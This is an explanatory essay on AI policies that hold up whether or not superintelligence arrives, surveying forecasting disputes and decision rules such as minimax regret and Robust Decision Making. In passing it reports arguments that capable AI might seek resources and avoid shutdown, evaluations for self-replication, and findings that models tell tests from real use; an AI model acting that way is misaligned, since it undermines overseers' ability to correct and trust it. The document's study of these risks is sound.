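# AI policies that make sense whether or not superintelligence is achievable

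## The dispute over superintelligence and the policy problem it creates

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and the people who shape AI policy disagree about whether anyone could, how soon, and whether humans would stay in control afterwards. Believers think it is achievable soon enough that policy should prepare for it now, while sceptics think it is impossible, incoherent as an idea, or too distant to plan for. Governments have to write rules for AI while taking advice from both groups, so it helps to know which measures both have reason to accept.

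Strong AGI (strong artificial general intelligence) means AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. Superintelligence would far surpass those humans. People use "AGI" alone more loosely in public debate. *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, often uses it for AI about as capable as humans on cognitive tasks, and warns that the term has acquired conflicting definitions. A forecaster who gives a date for AGI may therefore mean a much weaker system than strong AGI.

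Believers and sceptics often conflate three questions: whether superintelligence could exist at all, whether anyone could build it within the years a given law has to cover, and whether people could control it if someone did. Answering yes to one does not settle the next. A person may grant that nothing in physics forbids superintelligence and still expect none before 2100, which for a statute drafted in 2027 is practically the same as never. Another may expect it by 2030 and regard control as ordinary engineering. Evidence also bears on the questions unequally; a startling new model is some evidence about timing but hardly any about control.

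### Three pictures of AI's future

After workshops with more than 300 people, the Federation of American Scientists sorted the debate into three rough camps, which it calls mirage, normal technology and autonomous power. Many people hold views from more than one camp. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has campaigned against building superintelligence, paid for the project.

Members of the mirage camp think the generality of current AI is an illusion. Developers can game benchmarks (the standardised tests on which they compare models), companies choose their own demonstrations, and people readily assume that fluent text comes from a mind. AI has already gone through "summers" of grand promises and "winters" in which funding fell sharply. The camp sees talk of superintelligence more as a way to sustain investment than as a forecast. It thinks buyers should want proof that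 a particular tool does a particular job, though it does not claim that AI is useless. Because even a limited technology can do a great deal of damage when widely used, the camp also warns that officials absorbed in hypothetical machines will neglect fraud, bad procurement, bias and products that fail.

The best-known statement of the normal technology view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and reject the view of AI as a separate species. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products from it, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Each stage, they argue, has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first central power station and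 visible gains in productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign whole factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Progress is slower where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help spot cases the doctor has missed. The cycle of practice and improvement took more than two decades for self-driving cars, but only hours for AlphaZero, a game-playing program.

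Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and people to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI. They therefore favour resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They argue that drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI is hard to control would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

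Most believers in superintelligence belong to the autonomous power camp. They think that current systems may be on a path to abilities well beyond human ones, that the fastest progress could come within years, and that even well-intentioned builders might lose control. One of their arguments is that AI could soon speed up the development of better AI, creating a feedback loop, because it is getting good at software engineering and AI research consists largely of software engineering. Another is that more resources, continued operation and influence over one's surroundings help with almost any ambitious objective, so a capable system pursuing one would have reason to seek all three, even if nobody designed it to be hostile. If they are right, even a low probability of extinction is enough to make control a top priority. Many in the camp also have very large hopes for what such systems could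 do for science and medicine.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, gives the feedback loop a timeline in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. It became the main rival to the Princeton essay, and members of the two teams have since published a joint article on where they agree.

### Why the camps diverge

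Much of the dispute depends on what people compare AI with. Those who compare it with cryptocurrency expect a crash, those who compare it with electricity expect decades of rebuilding around it, and those who compare it with the arrival of a cleverer species expect a contest that humans lose. None of these comparisons is a finding, but each largely determines the conclusion people draw from it.

The camps also disagree about what counts as evidence. Believers extrapolate from benchmark trends, while people who see AI as a normal technology look at failed deployments, labour statistics and slow adoption in hospitals or government. Some believers think it is a mistake to wait for direct evidence of the most extreme risks, because the harm might come first. They rely instead on thought experiments, which the other side doesn't consider evidence.

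The views also differ on how quickly AI could change the world, depending on where they place the bottleneck. A run of inventions could change it quickly if the hard part is inventing better models, but not if the hard part is getting organisations to absorb them. These disputes rest on a disagreement about who acts. In the mirage picture, only people do. In the normal technology picture, the actors are people and institutions working with AI. In the autonomous power picture, the AI system may itself become an actor, and rules that only restrain human misuse would then fail to cover the system's own actions.

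### How large the disagreement is

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, measured the gap between people who are worried about AI and people who are not, and tried to narrow it. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 22 people for eight weeks of reading, forecasting and argument. Eleven were "skeptics", including nine superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other eleven were "concerned" experts, whom the researchers found through staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median probability was initially 0.1% among skeptics and 25% among concerned participants. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and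 20%.

Most of these skeptics expected powerful AI. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, compared with 88% for the concerned group. The two groups therefore largely agreed that very capable machines would arrive this century, but disagreed about how long AI would then take to get far beyond human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would remain to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

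Misunderstanding probably does not explain why eight weeks of argument changed so little, since each group could summarise the other's case well and the median skeptic had put in 80 hours. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little. The participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, would find a system able to replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Averaged over both possible answers, learning the result would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

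Even informative evidence moves people slowly. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a skeptic who starts at 1% and considers a question with a one-in-five chance of a yes. A yes raises the forecast to about 3.4%, and a no lowers it to about 0.4%. They count that question as informative, yet even a yes leaves the skeptic far below 20%.

The remaining disagreement seemed to reflect different worldviews. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that cleverer species have often driven others extinct. The groups' risk estimates were much closer when they covered a thousand years and included mass death or misery as well as extinction, with the skeptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

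The researchers chose only 22 people, and chose them because they disagreed, so the 250-fold figure measures the distance between two selected groups, not the spread of expert opinion. People who disagree about the probability may still agree on policy. One skeptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying, since both were far too high. However, 1% is about eight times the skeptics' final median.

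Larger surveys find fewer people at the extremes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May, reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding but well short of superintelligence. It requires a system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

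The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of AI-caused disasters, made in May and June. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The panel also forecast the chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, and forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence still face this risk.

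Experts disagree with one another and are also unsure of their own forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The foreign policy specialists surveyed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026) also disagreed on almost everything except that governments were failing to keep up.

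### The evidence of late 2026

Some of these forecasts were soon out of date. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere" (December 2026).

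Accounts differ on how much AI is speeding up AI companies' own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (Decrypt, October 2026).

People who expect superintelligence now expect it sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Kokotajlo, all thought it likely that 2027 would bring an AI system so good at research that a company would rather keep it than the best human team in the world. They had read METR's estimate before the Riemann proof appeared. They put the chance of AI surpassing top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, and called for a pause. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up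 of the size they now inferred. That is a reason to take the speed-up seriously, but also to be wary of dates from the same model. They acknowledge that their analysis was hurried and may contain errors.

By then the alarm had spread beyond forecasters. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development.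 People can hold that policy preference without expecting superintelligence soon.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but later had doubts about the conclusions others were drawing from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research is evidence only about the automation of AI research. To get from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that beats experts at everything, developers may need data from fields outside AI, which more automated researchers would not necessarily supply. Faster AI research therefore gives people who already expected this bottleneck no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds the bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have settled whether it exists.

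The proofs are strongest as evidence against the mirage camp, whose members expected the limits of current systems to persist. They are weaker evidence against the normal technology thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that their case for slow impact would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up arbitrarily, and a proof is progress of that kind. A computer can also easily check every step in mathematics, but nobody can check the work of a hospital or a tax office that way. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that AI's effect on real-world software engineering appeared modest now looks dated. But refuting their central claim would take evidence that large organisations had been transformed within a few years, which a theorem does not provide.

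### Acting before the evidence settles

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to irreversible damage. People on both sides of the dispute over superintelligence contributed to the report. Kapoor helped to write it, and Narayanan advised on it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of human extinction. The report makes no policy recommendations.

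One of the two errors is harder to reverse than the other. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, although firms and agencies will have organised themselves around it by then, but no one can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published the learned parameters for anyone to download. Waiting also does not guarantee better information. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They considered a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

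Averaging the two groups' estimates will not help much. The average of 0.001 and 0.25 is about 0.126, which describes neither group's view and doesn't explain why they disagree. In CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance, and he illustrates the difference with a die. Suppose you know that one face has a star and that three others might. One sixth is a reasonable answer to how confident you should be that a star will come up, and four sixths is a reasonable answer to whether one could. A single probability hides the gap between these answers, and for AI that gap is most of what a policymaker needs to know. When the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them, they face deep uncertainty. A government in that position needs rules it can defend without first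 deciding which side is right.

Four kinds of policy may make sense whether or not superintelligence is achievable. Incident reporting requires companies to tell an authority when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Liability makes those who build or deploy AI pay for the harm it does. Access controls limit who can obtain dangerous capabilities. Capability-triggered rules impose a duty only when tests show, or experts expect, that an AI system has a specified ability.

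## Tests for whether a policy holds up under rival forecasts

A government that cannot tell whether superintelligence is coming can still compare how each policy would turn out in either case. Decision theorists have devised several rules for making that comparison, which require different information and do not always favour the same policy.

Suppose a government has four options. It could pass no new rule. It could adopt a baseline that requires AI companies to report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. It could keep that baseline and also require a licence from any company once one of its systems showed a specified dangerous ability. Or it could require every AI developer to get a licence now. The table gives invented losses for each option, covering both the harm AI does and the burdens of the policy, including useful products delayed or never released.

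| Policy | Loss if AI stays normal | Loss if superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 10 | 1,000 |
| Reporting and security baseline | 6 | 700 |
| Baseline plus triggered licence | 8 | 400 |
| Licence for everyone now | 200 | 300 |

The units are arbitrary. The losses in the last column are averages over good and bad outcomes, so they do not depend on superintelligence always ending in disaster.

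### Expected loss and break-even probabilities

The textbook method is to multiply each loss by the probability of its future and add the results. If p is the probability that superintelligence arrives while the policy is in force, the baseline's expected loss is 6(1 − p) + 700p, and the triggered licence's is 8(1 − p) + 400p. At a probability of 25%, the triggered licence has the lowest expected loss, 106, compared with 179.5 for the baseline, 225 for the immediate licence and 257.5 for no new rule.

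Sceptics and believers will not agree on p, but they may still agree on a policy. The triggered licence has a lower expected loss than the baseline when p is above 2/302, or about 0.7%, and a lower expected loss than the immediate licence when p is below 192/292, or about 66%. It is therefore the best policy both for someone who puts p at 2% and for someone who puts it at 60%.

A sceptic who puts the chance of superintelligence at 0.1% still prefers the baseline, which has an expected loss of about 6.7, against 8.4 for the triggered licence. Better arguments about superintelligence or a cheaper licence might change this person's mind. The two policies would tie if the triggered licence's loss in the normal future fell from 8 to about 6.3. Supporters could aim for that by cutting what companies and officials spend on preparing for a trigger that never fires.

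The figures of 0.001 and 0.25 from the study of skeptics and concerned experts are probabilities of existential catastrophe, so they cannot be used as values of p.

The value of p also depends on how long the policy lasts. Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* reproduces a forecast by Kokotajlo, who moved to earlier dates later in 2026. The forecast is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which falls short of superintelligence. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after that.

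The essay's author gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, with an 80% interval from three years to 100. For a law that lasts one presidential term, both forecasts fall well inside the range where the triggered licence is best. Over three terms, Kokotajlo's total reaches 76%, which would favour the immediate licence if the losses stayed the same.

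Forethought recommends planning for the full range of dates when superintelligence might arrive. One mistake is to use uncertainty as a reason to pick a convenient date, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Another is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until the event is close and only blunt emergency measures remain. Forethought argues that governments should hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Later dates also matter, because by 2035 different companies may lead the field and new techniques may have replaced current ones. A rule written around today's leaders may no longer fit.

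### Dominance

The government can compare the baseline with doing nothing without estimating the probability of superintelligence. The baseline loses less both if AI stays normal (6 against 10) and if superintelligence arrives (700 against 1,000), so in the terms of decision theory it dominates doing nothing. It would still do so if every loss in the second column were a thousand times larger. Someone who considers superintelligence incoherent can ignore that column and still support the baseline, because it is a no-regrets measure, one whose benefits exceed its costs even if the feared or hoped-for future never comes.

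Dominance seldom settles a whole decision. The triggered licence also dominates doing nothing, but neither the triggered licence nor the baseline dominates the other. Dominance doesn't rule out the immediate licence either, because no other policy does better if superintelligence arrives.

Whether a policy dominates also depends on the estimates in the first column. A sceptic who thinks incident reports cost more than the harm they prevent might put the baseline's loss at 12 instead of 6, and the baseline would no longer dominate. Evidence from existing industries can help resolve this dispute because it concerns paperwork and ordinary accidents.

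The argument also assumes that the policy does not affect whether superintelligence arrives. Suppose the chance of superintelligence is 1% with no new rule. If the baseline raised that chance to about 2% by reassuring investors, it would lose its whole advantage. An increase that large may be unlikely, but a licensing law could well slow development or move it abroad. Anyone comparing licences has to consider their effect on the probability of superintelligence as well as on the losses.

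### Minimax regret

A government can also use minimax regret to choose among the remaining policies without assigning probabilities to different futures. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) traces the method to Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage in the early 1950s. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its outcome and that of the best policy for that future. The government works out each policy's largest possible regret and picks the policy for which it is smallest.

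If AI stays normal, the lowest available loss is 6, from the baseline. If superintelligence arrives, it is 300, from the immediate licence. The triggered licence's loss exceeds these by 2 in the first future and 100 in the second, and these differences are its regrets. Its largest regret, 100, is the lowest of any policy, compared with 194 for the immediate licence, 400 for the baseline and 700 for no new rule. A policy is robust if it does acceptably well in both futures, and the triggered licence may do so even though it is the best policy in neither.

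A government using a more cautious rule, maximin, would choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome. It would pick the immediate licence, because 300 is less than 400. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants this approach, because it poses a real risk of catastrophe that is hard to quantify. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, a paper on regulating when officials can describe the outcomes but not assign them probabilities, acknowledges that maximin is tempting in such cases. But maximin, unlike minimax regret, does not take the cost of caution into account. A government following it would choose the immediate licence even if that saved only 1 when superintelligence arrived and cost 192 more than the triggered licence in a normal future.

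Sceptics may still object to minimax regret because it gives superintelligence the same weight whether its probability is 1% or 99%. The parties do not have to agree on a probability, but they do have to agree to include superintelligence among the futures in the table. Someone who thinks it is impossible has no reason to consider regret in that future.

The rule also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If every loss in the second column were ten times larger, the triggered licence's largest regret would rise to 1,000, while the immediate licence's would stay at 194. The government should then choose the immediate licence, as it should for any factor above 1.94. Comparisons of expected loss would change too. With losses ten times larger, the break-even probability between the baseline and the triggered licence falls to about 0.07%, so the sceptic, who puts the probability at 0.1%,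 now prefers the triggered licence. The break-even between the triggered and immediate licences falls from 66% to about 16%.

Minimax regret therefore removes the need to agree on probabilities, but people must still agree on how much damage each outcome would do. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the policy research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty to include disagreement over how to value outcomes as well as over their probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a way to narrow the disagreement about damage. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, insurance analysts would estimate the probability and losses of each, and both groups would keep revising their work in response to each other. This seems more promising for attacks that resemble past disasters than for a loss of control over superintelligence, for which insurers have no past losses to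 use as a comparison.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose a legislator proposes a ban on training new models, with losses of 500 if AI stays normal and 50 if superintelligence arrives. The ban does badly under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 494. But it lowers the best available loss under superintelligence from 300 to 50, which raises the largest regret to 350 for the triggered licence and 250 for the immediate licence. Under this rule, the government should therefore switch to the immediate licence, although neither licence has changed. Campaigners could exploit this by proposing extreme measures they do not expect to pass. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes such reversals as very widespread under minimax regret.

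The same paper points out that choices between pairs of policies can be circular under minimax regret. Suppose that policy A loses 0, 1 and 3 in three possible futures, B loses 3, 0 and 1, and C loses 1, 3 and 0. By minimax regret, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A legislature voting on two policies at a time could then choose any of the three, depending on the order of the votes. The paper nevertheless suggests that minimax regret may match how people often decide when they have little information.

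### Robust Decision Making

Real decisions involve far more than two possible futures. Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, lets analysts vary many assumptions at once. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual practice of agreeing on a forecast and then choosing the policy that suits it. Under that practice, disputes over the forecast can cause gridlock, and too much trust in it can produce a plan that fails if the future turns out differently.

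In Robust Decision Making, decision makers first set out their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then use a computer model to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, and search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure. Both groups look for ways to fix the plan's weaknesses, compare the costs and test the revised plan.

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. It had not considered climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about climate, costs and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120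 cases.

Lempert and colleagues found that costs were high only when precipitation decreased by at least 10%, the share of it seeping into the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency could therefore look for ways to adapt the plan instead of replacing it. If it kept the same early investments but checked the gap between supply and demand every five years, and acted whenever the gap passed a set limit, failures fell to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with some extra early work on recycling and on storing surplus water, which left 25 failures.

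The agency also won support for the new plan from constituents and ratepayers who doubted climate change. That makes the case a useful precedent for AI, though the account comes from the method's developers. The number of failures depends on which futures the analysts put in the sample, so failure in 120 of 200 cases does not mean a 60% chance of failure.

RAND's study of terrorism insurance shows how one fixed assumption can determine the result of an analysis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and Congress promised to compensate them for losses from very large attacks if they offered cover again. In 2007 Congress debated whether renewing the law would cost taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that it would, because they assumed that a future Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing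 after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption and 16 others across thousands of runs, and found that renewal saved money at almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed the law. The agencies were wrong about how politicians would behave, so a better forecast of terrorism alone would not have corrected their mistake.

The table's invented loss of 400 for the triggered licence similarly rests on an unstated assumption that the trigger fires in time. If it does not, the company carries on without a licence and the loss is 700, as in the baseline. At a 25% probability of superintelligence, the triggered licence still beats the baseline if the trigger has more than about a 2% chance of working. At 50%, it beats the immediate licence only if that chance is above about 69%. People who think superintelligence is more likely should want a more reliable trigger.

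In Robust Decision Making, signposts are events that prompt a change of plan. A water agency can measure its supply every five years, but signposts for AI may be harder to see. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, warns that companies and governments may keep the relevant information secret for as long as possible, leaving almost no time to react. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that false alarms make a trigger less credible and missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

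Nobody appears to have published a Robust Decision Making analysis of an AI policy. *Rebooting AI Governance* proposed applying methods for deep uncertainty to AI in August 2023. Mengesha recommends Robust Decision Making and proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, but does not run the analysis. The proposal for exploratory modelling reports no known computational work of this kind in AI governance, and calls for a model that could generate tens of thousands of scenarios for think tanks to test their policies against. RAND uses Robust Decision Making in areas such as water, energy and coastal planning, according to its *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025).

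In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, suggests testing a proposal by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals fail this test. A single story can expose a flaw, but it cannot show how many futures the flaw matters in. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used an OpenAI model as a panel of five judges to rate scenarios of harm to American news media in 2029 for severity, magnitude and plausibility. This method can cover many more scenarios, but it produces ratings of stories rather than the output of a model of how policies work.

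Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, comes closer to a comparison across futures, describing four that fall between radical abundance and human extinction. AI brings large benefits in all four, but the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption differs. Jackson argues that resilience mainly protects profit margins and competitive positions in the milder futures, and may decide whether organisations or even nations survive in the worst ones. This gives both sceptics and believers a reason to invest in resilience, but the argument rests on written scenarios and an analogy with fire, not on tests of specific measures.

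The main obstacle may be the lack of a suitable model. For the water agency, RAND could build on an existing water-planning platform. Nobody has a comparable model of how a licence affects the chance of losing control of AI, and sceptics of superintelligence and believers in it would disagree about its basic structure. Analysts could run rival models side by side, since the method uses models to trace the consequences of assumptions. They could then at least identify which assumptions a policy depends on, even if they couldn't establish which are true.

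### Option value

A choice that a government can change later is worth more than one it cannot, if the government expects to learn something in the meantime. Economists call the difference option value. The triggered licence has option value because the government can delay full licensing until someone finds a dangerous ability. Compared with the baseline, keeping that option makes the outcome worse by 2 if AI stays normal and better by 300 if superintelligence arrives.

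The value of keeping the choice open is the expected loss from the better of two firm commitments, the baseline alone or the immediate licence, minus the expected loss from the triggered licence. At a 25% probability of superintelligence, the better commitment is the baseline, with an expected loss of 179.5. The triggered licence's expected loss is 106, so the option's value is 73.5. At 0.1%, the value is negative because the triggered licence's expected loss is about 1.7 higher than the baseline's. The value peaks at a probability of about 33%, where each commitment has an expected loss of about 233 and the triggered licence about 136. The option is therefore most useful to a government that finds the two commitments equally attractive.

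RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend something similar for national strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AGI development takes, and preserve as many long-term options as possible. They do not propose winning a race to AGI or slowing progress towards it.

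But waiting helps only if useful information arrives before the choice disappears. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, doubts that time will resolve much of the uncertainty in AI policy. The paper is about narrow AI in public services, but its argument applies more widely. More facts can settle questions about the present state of the world, but not necessarily what "AI" should mean in a law, which options a government should consider, or what people ought to value. An agency could wait five years for evidence and still be unable to say which systems its rules cover.

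People also disagree about which mistakes are hard to reverse. Those who believe superintelligence is achievable can point to the release of open-weight models. Sceptics can reply that if licensing delays a useful medical tool, the resulting deaths are irreversible too. Option value supports caution about both kinds of mistake, so a government that uses it to justify delaying AI must also count the permanent losses the delay would cause.

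### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes two measures to report alongside a single probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The three visible faces of the partly hidden die are a star and two blanks, so Belief in a star is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who went only by the visible faces would put the probability at 1/3.

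Lohn writes such a judgement as a confidence triplet, three numbers adding up to one that represent certainty that something will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides the first number by the sum of the first two.

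Very different triplets can therefore produce the same probability, so an official who hears only the probability can't tell how much an adviser claims to know. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of superintelligence at 25%. The first has the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and claims to know everything relevant. Belief and Plausibility are then both 25%, and with the table's losses the triggered licence is the best choice. The second has the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] and claims to know almost nothing. Belief is then 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, and within that range the baseline, the triggered licence or the immediate licence could be best.

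The measures could also show where a disagreement lies. Lohn points out that the skeptics and the concerned experts, whose probabilities of catastrophe differed by a factor of 250, could have had the same Belief. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives a probability of 0.001, while [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 0.25. In that case the two groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn does not think this is what happened, since the concerned group seemed to have positive reasons for expecting catastrophe, but nobody asked the participants the questions that would settle it. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to ask experts how probable a risk is, and also how strong the evidence is that it will occur and that it will not.

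Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20%. If neither assigns the remaining 85% or 80% to any particular outcome, their combined Belief is 0.32 and their Plausibility is 1. If they instead assign the remainder to no catastrophe, the result depends on the method. Dempster's rule gives about 0.04 for both measures. Yager's rule, which treats conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that no method is always right and that some produce paradoxes. When experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility may not be valid lower and upper limits on the probability.

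The inputs are still guesses about something nobody has observed, and experts have less practice estimating Belief than probability. Lohn aims more to make uncertainty easier to understand and communicate than to make forecasts more accurate. An official who learns that the Belief in superintelligence is 0.1% and the Plausibility 99.7% still needs a rule for choosing between the licences, and minimax regret, for example, uses neither number.

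## When agreement between people with opposed forecasts counts as a justification

Two people with opposed forecasts may support the same policy only because each thinks the other's forecast is wrong. Suppose a bill loosens today's AI rules but imposes severe controls if superintelligence arrives. A lobbyist for AI companies who doubts that superintelligence is achievable might support the bill in the belief that the controls will never apply, while an AI safety campaigner supports it expecting them to apply soon. Each might oppose the bill after adopting the other's forecast, so a legislator who concludes from their support that it makes sense under either forecast could be mistaken.

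### Spurious unanimity

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity and uses it to attack the Pareto principle, the economists' rule that a policymaker should follow any preference everyone shares. A poor country with old traditions, for example, could build a bridge to a richer, faster-changing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away the old way of life. The rest want to keep the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but if it does sweep away the old way of life, those who wanted to keep it will regret having agreed. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives a starker example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident of winning.

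The algebra is short. Let E be an event, and let c and d be two outcomes. Policy A produces c if E happens and d if it does not, while policy B does the reverse. A person's expected gain from choosing A over B is

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(d)],

where P stands for that person's probabilities and U for how much they value each outcome. Both factors are positive for someone who thinks E likely and prefers c. Both are negative for someone who thinks E unlikely and prefers d. Either way the product is positive, so both people choose A. If they shared either their beliefs or their values, they would no longer agree. The loss table used earlier to compare licences gave everyone the same losses, so people who chose the same licence at 2% and at 60% agreed genuinely.

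Mongin argues that a policymaker needs reasons, that a bare preference is not a reason, and that people's reasons for wanting the bridge contradict each other. Their agreement therefore supports neither building it nor leaving it unbuilt. A unanimous vote in parliament can give a law authority whatever the members' motives, but it doesn't show that the law is good.

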